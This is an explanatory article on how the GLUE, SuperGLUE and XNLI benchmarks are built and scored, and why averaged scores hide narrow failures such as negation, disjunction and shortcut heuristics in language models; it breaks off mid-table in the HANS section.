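# Why GLUE, SuperGLUE and XNLI miss fine-grained weaknesses in language models

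## What GLUE, SuperGLUE and XNLI ask and how they are scored

GLUE, SuperGLUE and XNLI are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare language models. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) and XNLI (the Cross-lingual Natural Language Inference corpus) date from 2018, and SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, from 2019. In all three, a model reads a sentence, a pair of sentences or a short passage and picks a label or a short answer. GLUE and SuperGLUE cover only English and combine the scores from several tasks into one, while XNLI has a single task in fifteen languages.

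Many readers have taken a high score on these tests as a sign that a model understands language in general. The designers gave them some reason to. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) wanted a simple, hard-to-game measure of progress towards technology that understands English in general. Whether a high score shows such understanding depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A model can do well overall and still fail on one narrow, specific skill, such as counting the letters in a word or interpreting "or". These benchmarks can easily miss such fine-grained weaknesses, partly because of the format of the tasks and how the scores are calculated.

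### What the items look like

The simplest GLUE items are single sentences. The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) collects example sentences from books and articles on linguistic theory, and the model decides whether each is grammatical English. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced the model T5, reprints one of them in an appendix: "John made Bill master of himself." The correct label is "acceptable".

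In a paraphrase task, the model judges whether two sentences are equivalent. The same appendix has a pair from the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), whose sentences come from online news. One sentence quotes Donald Rumsfeld: "We acted because we saw the existing evidence in a new light". The other reports the same remark with "the administration" in place of "we", and the correct label is "equivalent".

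The third kind of item, natural language inference (NLI), matters most here because it makes up four of GLUE's nine tasks and all of XNLI. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In one English XNLI item, the premise is "You don't have to stay there", the hypothesis is "You can leave", and the label is entailment. The label depends on what follows from the premise, and a true hypothesis may not follow from it. In one SuperGLUE item, the premise reports that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer, and the hypothesis is "Christopher Reeve had an accident." He did have one, but the correct label is no entailment because the premise does not mention it.

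People read these sentences as letters and words, but a model receives them as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text before it reaches the model, so a common word may be one token and a rare word several. None of the examples above requires knowledge of spelling.

The table gives the nine tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, put together and the eight in SuperGLUE.

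| Task | The model reads | The model answers | Training examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GLUE** | | | | |
| CoLA | one sentence | grammatical or not | 8,500 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | one sentence from a film review | positive or negative | 67,000 | accuracy |
| MRPC | two news sentences | same meaning or not | 3,700 | accuracy, F1 |
| QQP | two questions from the website Quora | same meaning or not | 364,000 | accuracy, F1 |
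| STS-B | two sentences | similarity from 1 to 5 | 7,000 | two correlations |
| MNLI | premise and hypothesis | entailment, contradiction or neutral | 393,000 | accuracy |
| QNLI | a question and a Wikipedia sentence | sentence holds the answer or not | 105,000 | accuracy |
| RTE | premise and hypothesis | entailment or not | 2,500 | accuracy |
| WNLI | a sentence with a pronoun, and a version with a noun in its place | entailment or not | 634 | accuracy |
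| **SuperGLUE** | | | | |
| BoolQ | a passage and a question | yes or no | 9,427 | accuracy |
| CB | a short text and a clause taken from it | entailment, contradiction or neutral | 250 | accuracy, F1 |
| COPA | a premise and two alternatives | the likelier cause or effect | 400 | accuracy |
| MultiRC | a paragraph, a question and candidate answers | true or false for each candidate | 5,100 | F1, exact match |
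| ReCoRD | a news article and a sentence with a gap | the missing name, from a list | 101,000 | F1, exact match |
| RTE | as in GLUE | as in GLUE | 2,500 | accuracy |
| WiC | two snippets that share a word | same sense or not | 6,000 | accuracy |
| WSC | a sentence with a marked pronoun and noun | same referent or not | 554 | accuracy |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives that the model finds, which makes it useful when one label is much more common than another. Matthews correlation is also useful in that case, and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing. Exact match, used in MultiRC, gives credit for a question only if the model judges every candidate answer correctly.

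SuperGLUE's items are longer and more varied than GLUE's. In one BoolQ item, a Google user typed "is barq's root beer a pepsi product", and a Wikipedia paragraph shows that it is not. In a COPA item, the model reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and chooses whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. In a WiC item, it decides whether "board" has the same meaning in "Room and board" as in a sentence about a man who nailed boards across windows. No task in either suite requires a model to write a sentence. The model chooses among two or three options in every task except STS-B, where it gives a similarity score, and ReCoRD, where it chooses a name.

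### Why the designers chose this format

Wang and colleagues designed GLUE to work with any model that can take a single sentence or a pair of sentences and return a prediction. They based every task on existing datasets, which they believed researchers already considered challenging and interesting, and relied on that tacit agreement instead of making a new argument for what to test. They also deliberately mixed large datasets with very small ones. A model that learns each task separately should do badly on a task with 634 training examples, so the small tasks favour models that carry over linguistic knowledge from elsewhere.

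Fine-tuning soon became the standard way to transfer what a model has learned to a new task. A developer first trains a model on a lot of unlabelled text, then continues training it on the labelled examples of one task. For their SuperGLUE baselines, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Google's BERT model for each task, with at most ten passes through the data. For a typical sentence-pair task, they joined the two texts with a separator, ran them through BERT and passed one summary vector to a simple classifier. A GLUE or SuperGLUE score from this period therefore measures a model's performance after training on hundreds or thousands of questions of the same type, often by the same annotators.

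Training a system on the test questions would make its score worthless. For four of GLUE's tasks (CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI), the test labels had never been public. Competitors downloaded the unlabelled test items, ran their system and uploaded its predictions to a website, which scored them. GLUE allowed two submissions a day, to stop competitors from tuning their systems to the hidden answers by trial and error. SuperGLUE added a limit of six a month. Automatic scoring made an open competition of this size practical, and it requires answers that a program can compare with a key.

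The GLUE website ranked systems by macro-average, the mean of the task scores, with every task weighted equally regardless of its size. If a task had two metrics, the site averaged those first. Wang and colleagues kept this rule for SuperGLUE, explaining that they had no fair criterion for weighting the tasks differently.

Because GLUE weights its nine tasks equally, a single question affects the overall score far more in a small test set than in a large one. WNLI has 146 test items and QQP has 391,000. One more correct answer on WNLI raises the GLUE score by about 0.08 points, while one more on QQP changes it by a few hundred-thousandths of a point. In 2018 all the GLUE baselines received 65.1 on WNLI, the score for always giving the more common answer, because none of them could beat it. GLUE and SuperGLUE also come with a diagnostic set, which experts wrote and tagged by linguistic phenomenon,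 but it does not count towards the main score.

### How SuperGLUE's designers picked its tasks

SuperGLUE kept the two hardest tasks in GLUE, RTE and the pronoun problems from which WNLI was made. To find the other tasks, Wang and colleagues publicly called for proposals, received about 30, and judged them on six criteria.

To be included in SuperGLUE, a task had to test the ability to understand and reason about English texts. It had to be beyond the best systems of the day but within reach of most college-educated English speakers, which excluded tasks that need specialist knowledge, such as those based on medical notes or scientific papers. It also needed an automatic metric that agrees well with human judgement. Some text-generation tasks failed this test because their usual metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, mostly count overlapping strings of words and can disagree with readers' judgements. Public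 training data had to exist already, because a new dataset may have unknown flaws. The designers preferred tasks with a simple input and output format, so that competitors would not spend their effort building architectures for individual tasks. The data's licence had to permit use and redistribution for research.

Proposed datasets failed these criteria for different reasons. Many medical datasets were excluded because their owners require credentials for access. QuAC, a set of question-and-answer dialogues, and STREUSLE, a corpus with detailed annotation of word meanings and multiword expressions, differed too much in format from the other tasks. Crowdworkers found the labels for a dataset of insincere Quora questions so hard to apply that they scored 66.7, below BERT's 67.2.

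Other tasks were already too easy for machines. On a task of judging whether search queries are well formed, BERT reached 82.3% against an estimated 88.4% for people, a gap the designers considered too small. PAWS ("Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling") was built to catch models that call two sentences paraphrases because they share the same words. The designers dropped it because BERT's overall score was already high, at 91.9% against 84% for the crowdworkers.

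That decision is reasonable for a benchmark meant to track progress, which needs room for scores to improve. But for each task, the filter compared only one overall human score with one overall machine score. None of the six criteria required the suite to cover a particular set of linguistic skills, and such a simple format left little room for annotation as detailed as STREUSLE's.

### XNLI: one task in fifteen languages

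Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) built *XNLI* to test how well models trained on a task in one language, usually English, perform it in others. Companies need such models because their systems must work in many languages, and nobody can collect labelled training data in all of them.

XNLI uses new English material because the test labels of MNLI were private. It draws 250 premises from each of ten sources, including telephone conversations, government documents and a 1922 novel. Crowdworkers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one per label, which produced 7,500 pairs. Professional translators then translated the pairs into 14 other languages: Arabic, Bulgarian, Chinese, French, German, Greek, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Thai, Turkish, Urdu and Vietnamese. The full corpus has 112,500 pairs, and each translated pair keeps the label of its English original. In one Russian item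 labeled contradiction, the premise means "And we have been doing this for 85 years now" and the hypothesis means "We have only just started doing this".

The 7,500 pairs are used only for development and testing. The training data are usually MNLI's 393,000 English examples, so a model may be tested in Swahili without ever having seen a labelled Swahili example. The metric is accuracy, and random guessing gets about a third of the answers right. Because the items correspond across languages, researchers can compare a model's Urdu and French scores on the same content. XNLI adds languages to GLUE but keeps MNLI's kind of question and three possible answers.

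### The leaderboards from 2018 to 2021

GLUE remained a hard test for about a year. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 63.7 for the strongest early baseline that used neither multitask learning (training on several tasks together) nor pretraining above the word level. In 2018, OpenAI's first GPT scored 72.8 and BERT scored 80.2. By early July 2019 the best system, XLNet, scored 88.4, above the 87.1 that people scored on the same tasks (the human baseline).

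Scores improved at different rates across tasks. On RTE, they rose from about 56%, close to chance, to 86.3%. On WNLI, where entrants had long submitted the more common answer for every item, a method for generating extra training data raised scores to 90.4%, compared with about 96% for people. XLNet beat the human estimate on four of the nine tasks, enough to raise its average above the human average.

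SuperGLUE reopened the gap between human and model scores. Its human baseline was 89.8, while its best starting system, a BERT with extra training on related datasets, scored 71.5. Always choosing the most frequent answer scored 47.1. Models closed the gap in about a year and a half. According to *DeBERTa* (2020), a Microsoft model of that name with 1.5 billion parameters reached 89.9 on December 29, 2020, and a combination of several such models had a score of 90.3 a week later.

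The single DeBERTa model that scored 89.9 overall did better than people on three tasks and worse on five.

| SuperGLUE task | People | DeBERTa | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 66.9 | 76.0 | +9.1 |
| ReCoRD | 91.5 | 94.3 | +2.8 |
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 90.4 | +1.4 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 93.2 | −0.4 |
| CB | 97.4 | 96.1 | −1.3 |
| COPA | 100.0 | 96.8 | −3.2 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 76.4 | −3.6 |
| WSC | 100.0 | 95.9 | −4.1 |
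| Macro-average | 89.8 | 89.9 | +0.1 |

The lead on MultiRC, where people did rather poorly, is larger than the losses on word senses and pronouns combined. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) pointed out that a higher average score than people's did not mean a higher score on every task, and suggested that SuperGLUE might soon need a replacement. The DeBERTa paper calls the result an important milestone towards general AI, but says in the next sentence that the model is by no means at the human level. The benchmark had reached saturation, meaning that top systems scored so close to the ceiling that it no longer separated them.

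By then, researchers had also begun testing models with few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a handful of solved examples into the model's input and the model answers the next one without further training. This is closer to how people use chatbots, and it gave much lower scores at first. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) compares GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, with DeBERTa on SuperGLUE. With one solved example per task, GPT-3 averaged 68.9 and DeBERTa 68.4. Fine-tuning raises DeBERTa's score by more than 20 points. A SuperGLUE score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the model was fine-tuned or prompted, and fine-tuned models closed much of the gap between the 2019 baselines and the human score.

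### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers no longer compete for the top of the leaderboards, but they still use the datasets, above all to test small encoders. An encoder is a model that turns text into vectors for classification or search and does not write text. Companies run encoders on every document and query, often on ordinary processors, so size and speed matter a good deal. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, November 2026) reports a GLUE average of 86.0 for an English encoder with 31 million parameters, which is higher than the much larger BERT-base (84.7) and lower than ModernBERT-base (88.4), an encoder from 2025. It also reports that a multilingual model scored 71.5% on the XNLI languages in its training corpus.

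These averages are not comparable with the old leaderboard scores. They cover eight tasks, excluding WNLI, and use the best result on the public development data from a range of training settings. So BERT-base can score 84.7 here even though BERT's leaderboard score was 80.2.

Models of this size can still improve on GLUE. In one family of encoders that Shtopko and colleagues cite, each doubling in size between 17 and 68 million parameters raises the score by about four points, while going from 400 million to a billion raises it by 0.8.

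Other researchers use parts of the suites as convenient tests for new methods. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses five GLUE tasks to test a change to networks that send each input through only some of their parts. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) uses XNLI to study how splitting words into tokens affects models for languages with little data. It mostly uses a tenth of the usual training set to imitate that scarcity. *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026) includes COPA in a set of quick checks.

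The format has also spread to languages that the originals left out. There are GLUE-style suites for Korean, Russian, Bulgarian and, since 2025, Sinhala. *ltzGLUE* (Plum, Körner and colleagues, 2026) added one for Luxembourgish, which has about 400,000 speakers. Only one of its eight tasks, RTE, is a translation of a GLUE dataset. The suite's acceptability data come in two versions. In one, the model labels each sentence correct or incorrect, as in CoLA. In the other, it must also say whether the fault in a bad sentence is a wrong verb form, a wrong adjective ending, missing words or a misspelling.

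## What a label and an average can and cannot show

Some limits of GLUE, SuperGLUE and XNLI follow from their design and can be identified without an experiment. A model that lacks a skill can still score well if no items require that skill, or if too few do to affect the average much. The model may also reach the right label without using the skill. Wrong or disputable labels can make it impossible to tell the model's mistakes from the annotators'. Each problem needs its own remedy. For example, a better way of averaging cannot expose a weakness in a skill that no task tests.

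### Skills that no item requires

None of the three benchmarks tests whether a model can write "hummingbird" without its vowels, mark which words in a sentence belong together, or describe the weather in exactly twelve words. These tasks require the model to write its own text, which nothing in the benchmarks requires. A short program can score the answers by counting words or comparing letters, but the tasks don't fit the simple formats or the focus on meaning that the designers wanted.

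The benchmarks could have tested these skills in the same format, for example with a yes/no question about whether "hummingbird" contains two m's. The designers sometimes simplified complicated tasks in this way. In Ultra-Fine Entity Typing, a system supplies descriptive tags for a phrase. When Wang and colleagues considered it for SuperGLUE, they offered one tag at a time and asked whether it applied. But such conversions change what a task measures, because someone who recognises a correct analysis of a sentence may be unable to produce one, and guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right.

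No task in GLUE, SuperGLUE or XNLI is defined in terms of letters, so labels should depend on spelling only in stray cases. CoLA comes closest, because a wrong verb ending can make a sentence ungrammatical, and "walk" and "walks" differ by one letter. But a model can know that the two forms behave differently without knowing how to spell either. In ReCoRD, the answer is a name, but the scoring accepts several forms of it. Some individual examples could still involve spelling. BoolQ's questions come from Google users, who may ask about spelling, but the accompanying Wikipedia passage then contains the answer. An MNLI or XNLI crowdworker could also have written a hypothesis about a word's letters. The Luxembourgish suite, which has a label for misspelled sentences, tests spelling more directly than any of the three.

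GLUE is also narrower than its nine tasks suggest, since seven of them require a model to compare two texts. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue that this favours Transformers, the type of network behind BERT, because their attention mechanism can relate words across both texts. Other equally plausible tasks might have encouraged other kinds of model. In their view, every benchmark reflects what its makers consider important.

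### Right answers without the skill

A choice among three labels carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits of information, and a choice between two carries at most one bit, so many different procedures can produce the same answer.

Suppose a model either has a skill and always answers correctly, or lacks it and guesses among three labels. A correct answer is three times as likely if the model has the skill, so each one triples the odds that it does. Ten correct answers multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Now suppose a model without the skill can use a shortcut that gives the right label nine times out of ten. Each correct answer then multiplies the odds by only 1.11, and ten multiply them by less than three. If the shortcut works on every item, correct answers provide no evidence that the model has the skill.

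A longer answer is harder to get right by luck. There are 26¹¹ strings of eleven letters, so writing "hummingbird" backwards could provide up to 52 bits of information, although a model might still have memorised the reversed word.

One item in GLUE's diagnostic set has the premise "Our deepest sympathies are with all those affected by this accident". The hypothesis expresses sympathy for "a victim who was affected", and the label is entailment. A reader can reason that what holds for everyone affected holds for any one of them, but a model may only have learned that "all" in a premise often goes with entailment. Wang and colleagues found that cues like "all" were often enough for their 2018 baselines to perform well on such items.

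SuperGLUE's supplementary test of gender bias, Winogender, has a similar problem. It presents pairs of items that differ only in the gender of a pronoun and measures how often a model gives both items the same answer. A program that always gives one answer scores a perfect 100 on this measure, with an accuracy of 50%. The BERT baseline scored 97.8, which looks almost unbiased, but its accuracy was 51.7%, little better than guessing.

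Test writers can make shortcuts less useful. "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse does not hold. The diagnostic set includes both directions, with different labels. A model that only checks which words the two sentences share, and ignores which one is the premise, will give both pairs the same label and get at least one wrong.

### Failures that disappear in the average

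If a phenomenon occurs in 2% of the items of one GLUE task and a model fails all of them, its score drops by 2 points on that task and by 2/9, or about 0.22 points, on the nine-task average. On MNLI, which has about 20,000 test items, that is about 400 wrong answers. Three wrong answers on WNLI, which has 146 test items, would lower the average by about the same amount. Failing every item is the worst case, since a model that guesses among three labels gets about a third of the items right and loses only 1.3 points on the task and 0.15 on the average.

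A loss this small is hard to distinguish from chance. A test set is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. The typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a model that answers a proportion *p* of *n* items correctly. For a score of 90% on WNLI's 146 items, it is √(0.9 × 0.1/146), or about 2.5 points. GLUE averages nine task scores, so this changes the overall score by 0.28 points. Sampling variation in GLUE's smallest task can therefore move the overall score more than a complete failure on 400 MNLI items.

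The same arithmetic applies to DeBERTa's 0.1-point lead over people on SuperGLUE. The suite's pronoun task, WSC, also has 146 test items, so DeBERTa's score of 95.9% on it has a standard error of 1.6 points. That equals 0.2 points on the eight-task average, which is twice the lead.

On a large task, better reporting would solve much of the problem. The 400 wrong answers are in the model's output, and anyone with the labels and a list of the relevant items could work out that it scored zero out of 400. On WNLI, 2% of the test set is three items. A model that guesses between two labels gets all three right one time in eight, so a test this small needs more items before a separate score would be very informative.

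### Wrong and disputed labels

The highest score a flawless model can get on a test depends on how many of the labels are right, and usually nobody knows that number. A flawless model would score 96% if 4% of the labels were wrong. A model could also score 96% on a correctly labelled test while failing every item that involves a particular phenomenon, if those items make up 4% of the test. When annotators make the same mistake as the model, the model's wrong answer counts as correct.

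SuperGLUE's CB task, which tests whether a model can tell if a writer is committed to a claim, uses only examples on which annotators agreed more than 80% of the time. Removing the disputed examples makes the labels more reliable, but the task no longer shows how a model handles sentences that people read in different ways.

Label errors can also reduce a task's influence on the overall ranking, even when all tasks have equal weight. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) consider replacing some of a task's labels at random. If a share α of the labels stays intact, a model's expected score changes from *s* to α*s* + (1 − α)*p*, where *p* is the score on random labels. On a three-way task with 10% random labels, a score of 90 becomes 84.3 and a score of 80 becomes 75.3. The better model's lead shrinks from 10 points to 9, so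 the task contributes less to the difference between the models' averages. Real annotation errors are rarely random, and they can do more harm than this calculation implies if they cluster on a difficult phenomenon.

### Other ways of combining the tasks

In a mean score, a point gained on one task makes up for a point lost on another. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) questions whether it should and turns to social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Each task is treated as a voter that ranks the models.

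Ranking models by majority vote across several measures can produce a cycle instead of a consistent order. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with older models on the formal logic questions in MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark. GPT-4 was the most accurate, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. By two measures to one, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects when they searched combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures.

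The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the difficulty is general. Take at least three models and at least two voters, and look for a rule that turns every possible set of rankings into one consistent overall ranking. The rule should satisfy three conditions:

- If every voter prefers model A to model B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single voter always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two, so adding a third model cannot reverse it.

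Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more models can meet a few basic fairness conditions at once. As Zhang and Hardt point out, the theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, whereas GLUE and SuperGLUE average scores. Averaging avoids Arrow's result but treats points on different tasks as comparable. That is a strong assumption for a suite that mixes accuracy with correlations and has some tasks on which progress is easier than on others.

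How people rank against models depends on the rule used to combine task scores. Rofin and colleagues re-ranked 30 entries on the GLUE leaderboard, including the human baseline. People came 15th under the mean. They came second under the plurality rule, which counts how often each entry comes first, because they were the best on several tasks, including RTE and MNLI. On SuperGLUE, three of the voting rules put people first. The mean was clearly more stable than the Borda rule, which gives a system points for each one it beats. When the researchers added systems to a leaderboard one by one, the order of the first two never changed under the mean, while under the Borda rule the order on GLUE changed about eight times per run.

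Others have proposed different formulas. *What are the best systems?* (2022) recommends the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that disagrees least with the individual task rankings, and finds that it leads to different conclusions about which systems are best. In *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, Shavrina and Malykh (2021) used geometric and harmonic means, which penalise very low scores more heavily, and concluded that models had not yet reached human level on SuperGLUE. That result depends on which scores are averaged. For the eight task scores given earlier, the geometric mean is 89.5 for DeBERTa and 89.1 for people, a larger lead than under the ordinary mean, because people's low score on MultiRC pulls their geometric mean down.

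How much the choice of tasks matters depends on which models are compared. Dehghani and colleagues ranked about 55 strong models on SuperGLUE by their average score on four of the eight tasks. Across the 70 possible selections of four tasks, six different models came first. But Zhang and Hardt found that the tasks within GLUE and within SuperGLUE rank the systems on the public leaderboards in much the same order. On their scale, where 0 means identical rankings and 1 means random ones, GLUE scored 0.16 and SuperGLUE 0.13, against 0.82 for the Open LLM Leaderboard, a more varied suite. Both findings can hold because tasks can consistently separate strong systems from weak ones and still rank a few close competitors at the top differently.

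A ranking is easier to trust when the tasks agree on it. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting gives consistent results when the rankings have enough common structure, for instance when the models can be placed along a single line and each measure ranks models higher the closer they are to some point on that line. But agreement also means the extra tasks add less information. Zhang and Hardt describe a suite whose tasks all agree as essentially a single-task benchmark. Every rule in this literature that starts from task scores misses a phenomenon that makes up 2% of one task, because the task score already averages it with the rest of the task.

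### The designers' side

Wang and colleagues recognised this problem. They wrote that GLUE's main tasks mostly reflect the kinds of examples that occur in applications, and supplied the diagnostic set for phenomena they considered important in their own right. They offered it as a tool for analysing errors and "not as a benchmark". On this view, it is reasonable to give a rare phenomenon little weight. If a construction makes up 2% of what users write, a model that cannot handle it should lose about 2 points. But a low weight understates the importance of rare errors that do serious harm, such as missing the "not" in a drug leaflet.

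They made a stronger claim about NLI as a format, which they thought could easily test every skill involved in understanding sentences except connecting language to the physical world. That may be close to true, since a suitable pair of sentences can test almost any point of meaning. But MNLI and XNLI may still contain too few of those pairs, or let models use shortcuts. The claim also doesn't cover spelling or writing a sentence of a given length, which are not part of understanding sentences in the usual sense.

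No finite test can cover every skill, but a gap in coverage becomes a fault when someone reads the score as a measure of general competence. According to the SuperGLUE paper (Wang et al.), a bad result on Winogender is clear evidence of gender bias, but a good result does not show that a model is unbiased. Similarly, a high GLUE average does not show that a model is generally competent.

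## Test sets built around one linguistic phenomenon

A model that fails on a rare construction may lose only a fraction of a point on GLUE. To see the failure, researchers have to collect enough examples of the construction to score it separately. They call a test a challenge set if only a model with one particular skill can do well on it. GLUE's diagnostic set is close to this, and for several years the leading systems looked much weaker on it than on the leaderboard.

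### GLUE's diagnostic set

Wang and colleagues started from a list of linguistic phenomena based roughly on an older inference test suite, FraCaS. For each phenomenon, they found a sentence in news, Reddit posts, Wikipedia or academic papers and edited it to make a pair. The two sentences in a pair share most of their words and structure, which leaves a model few superficial cues. Each sentence serves once as the premise and once as the hypothesis, so every pair yields two labelled examples, for a total of 1,100 examples.

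The examples fall into four categories. Lexical semantics is about word meaning, such as the relation between "affordable" and "unaffordable". Predicate-argument structure is about how the parts of a sentence fit together. For example, "Jake broke the vase" entails "the vase broke" but not "Jake broke". Logic covers words like "not", "or", "if" and "all", and knowledge covers facts and common sense. The categories contain 33 finer tags, and one example can have several.

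One pair tagged for double negation is "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". The longer sentence means that every hummingbird the speaker has seen was flying at the time. This is true of a birdwatcher who has seen hundreds, all in flight, and also of someone who has never seen one. The shorter sentence is true only of the person who has never seen one. It therefore entails the longer sentence, while the longer sentence neither entails nor contradicts it. A model that ignores "not flying" will treat the two as equivalent. A model that cancels the two negatives, as in "not impossible", will interpret the longer sentence to mean that the speaker has seen a hummingbird flying, and will wrongly answer "contradiction".

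Of the 1,100 labels, 42% are entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction, so a program that always answers "entailment" is right 42% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, Wang and colleagues scored the set with R₃, a version of the Matthews correlation for three labels, on which guessing again scores 0 and a perfect system 1. For a system that uses the three labels in the right proportions, the measure reduces to

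R₃ = (*a* − 0.352) / (1 − 0.352),

where *a* is accuracy and 0.352 (0.42² + 0.35² + 0.23²) is the accuracy such a system would reach by chance. An R₃ of 0.42 then corresponds to about 62% correct answers, and an R₃ of 0.80 to about 87%.

Experts wrote the examples in GLUE's diagnostic set to isolate particular skills. Six researchers in the field labelled 100 of them and averaged 0.80, while the best 2018 baseline scored 0.28. By July 2019, XLNet had overtaken people on the GLUE average, but performance on the diagnostic set stood at 0.42, as Wang and colleagues reported when they introduced SuperGLUE. That was only about a quarter of the way from the 2018 baseline to the human score.

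### Where the 2019 systems did worst

Progress was uneven. Scores on double negation had risen along with GLUE scores, but models still struggled with restrictivity, which is whether a modifier narrows what a noun refers to. For example, a student who has done all the homework due today may still have other homework to do. Models did even worse on disjunction and downward monotonicity, and they scored near or below chance on some phenomena.

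A disjunction joins alternatives with "or". "Life is either a daring adventure or nothing at all" does not entail "Life is a daring adventure", although the second sentence entails the first. With "and", dropping a part is safe. For example, if temperature and snow consistency must be just right, then temperature must be just right. A model that has learned to accept shortened sentences will do well on sentences with "and" but badly on those with "or".

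Monotonicity concerns whether a sentence still holds when a more general term replaces a more specific one. "I saw a hummingbird" entails "I saw a bird", and most simple statements are upward monotone in this way. Negation reverses the direction, so "I have never seen a bird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird", but not the reverse. The diagnostic set pairs a sentence in which the timing of a meeting "has not been set" with one in which it "has not been considered". Setting a time requires considering it, so "not considered" entails "not set", but a time that has not been set may still have been considered.

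The 2018 baselines suggest how a model can fall below chance here. Wang and colleagues examined the predictions of models with attention and found that the models responded to general and specific terms and to deleted words, but predicted entailment in the wrong direction, as if the word "not" were missing. These models had learned a rule that works for most sentences and applied it where it gives the opposite of the right answer.

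Scores for single phenomena can be noisy. The 1,100 examples are spread over 33 tags, and if a model gets half of the examples right on a tag with 30, its accuracy has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The designers also recommended comparing different models on the same category, not one model across categories, because the categories may differ in difficulty. A score near or below zero is still informative, especially if several models get one.

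### SuperGLUE's version and the strange score of Vega v2

SuperGLUE kept the diagnostic examples but dropped MNLI, the three-label task on which GLUE entrants had trained their models for the diagnostic. Wang and colleagues therefore merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not entailment" and asked entrants to submit predictions from their RTE models. The score is the ordinary Matthews correlation, multiplied by 100 on the leaderboard.

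*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the leaderboard scores of the five best systems. The table compares some of these scores with SuperGLUE's 2019 baselines. The last column gives the parity score on Winogender, which tests for gender bias.

| System | RTE accuracy | Diagnostic set | Winogender parity |
|---|---|---|---|
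| Averaged word vectors (2019 baseline) | 49.7 | −0.4 | 100.0 |
| BERT (2019 baseline) | 71.6 | 23.0 | 97.8 |
| BERT with extra training (2019 baseline) | 79.0 | 38.0 | 99.4 |
| Turing NLR v5 | 94.1 | 67.8 | 93.3 |
| ERNIE 3.0 | 92.6 | 68.6 | 92.7 |
| ST-MoE-32B | 93.5 | 72.3 | 96.1 |
| PaLM 540B | 94.1 | 72.9 | 95.5 |
| Vega v2 | 96.0 | −0.4 | 100.0 |
| People | 93.6 | 76.6 | 99.3 |

Apart from Vega v2, the leading systems had closed most of the wide gap with people seen in 2019. PaLM was 3.7 points behind, which corresponds to about two points of accuracy. That difference could be chance, because the human score comes from a sample of 100 examples. Crowdworkers were right on 88% of them, so the standard error is about three points of accuracy. But the diagnostic score averages over many phenomena, so a system that scores 72.9 may still fail completely on a few of them.

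Vega v2 ranked first overall on SuperGLUE, but its diagnostic score is what one would expect from random answers. Its other scores make it very unlikely that the system understood nothing about logic or sentence structure. It got 96.0% on RTE, the highest score in the table. The diagnostic set uses the same format as RTE, and its predictions are supposed to come from the same model. Systems with slightly lower RTE scores reached about 70 on the diagnostic set.

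Vega v2's two diagnostic scores, −0.4 and 100.0, are also identical to those of the weakest baseline, which represents each text as an average of its word vectors. A model can score 100.0 on parity by always giving the same answer. *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (2022), the developers' report, covers the eight tasks that count towards the ranking and does not discuss the diagnostics. Most likely, the team uploaded placeholder predictions for the two diagnostic sets, which don't affect the ranking, perhaps by reusing a baseline's file. This is an inference from the matching scores, but it explains them far better than a real drop in the model's ability between RTE and the diagnostic set would.

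Vega v2's odd score of 100.0 on Winogender affected how people read the SuperGLUE leaderboard. Declerck and colleagues count ten SuperGLUE tasks, including the two diagnostics, and write that machines outperform humans on six. Winogender is one of the six, but no other score in their table exceeds the human 99.3, so the count would be five without Vega v2's score.

### HANS: three shortcuts that usually work

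The diagnostic set covers many phenomena with a few examples each, whereas HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) uses thousands of examples to test a single suspicion. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI often judge entailment by checking whether the hypothesis repeats material from the premise. They distinguished three versions of this shortcut, which they call heuristics.

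| Heuristic | The model accepts any hypothesis that is | A pair on which this fails | MNLI training examples for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
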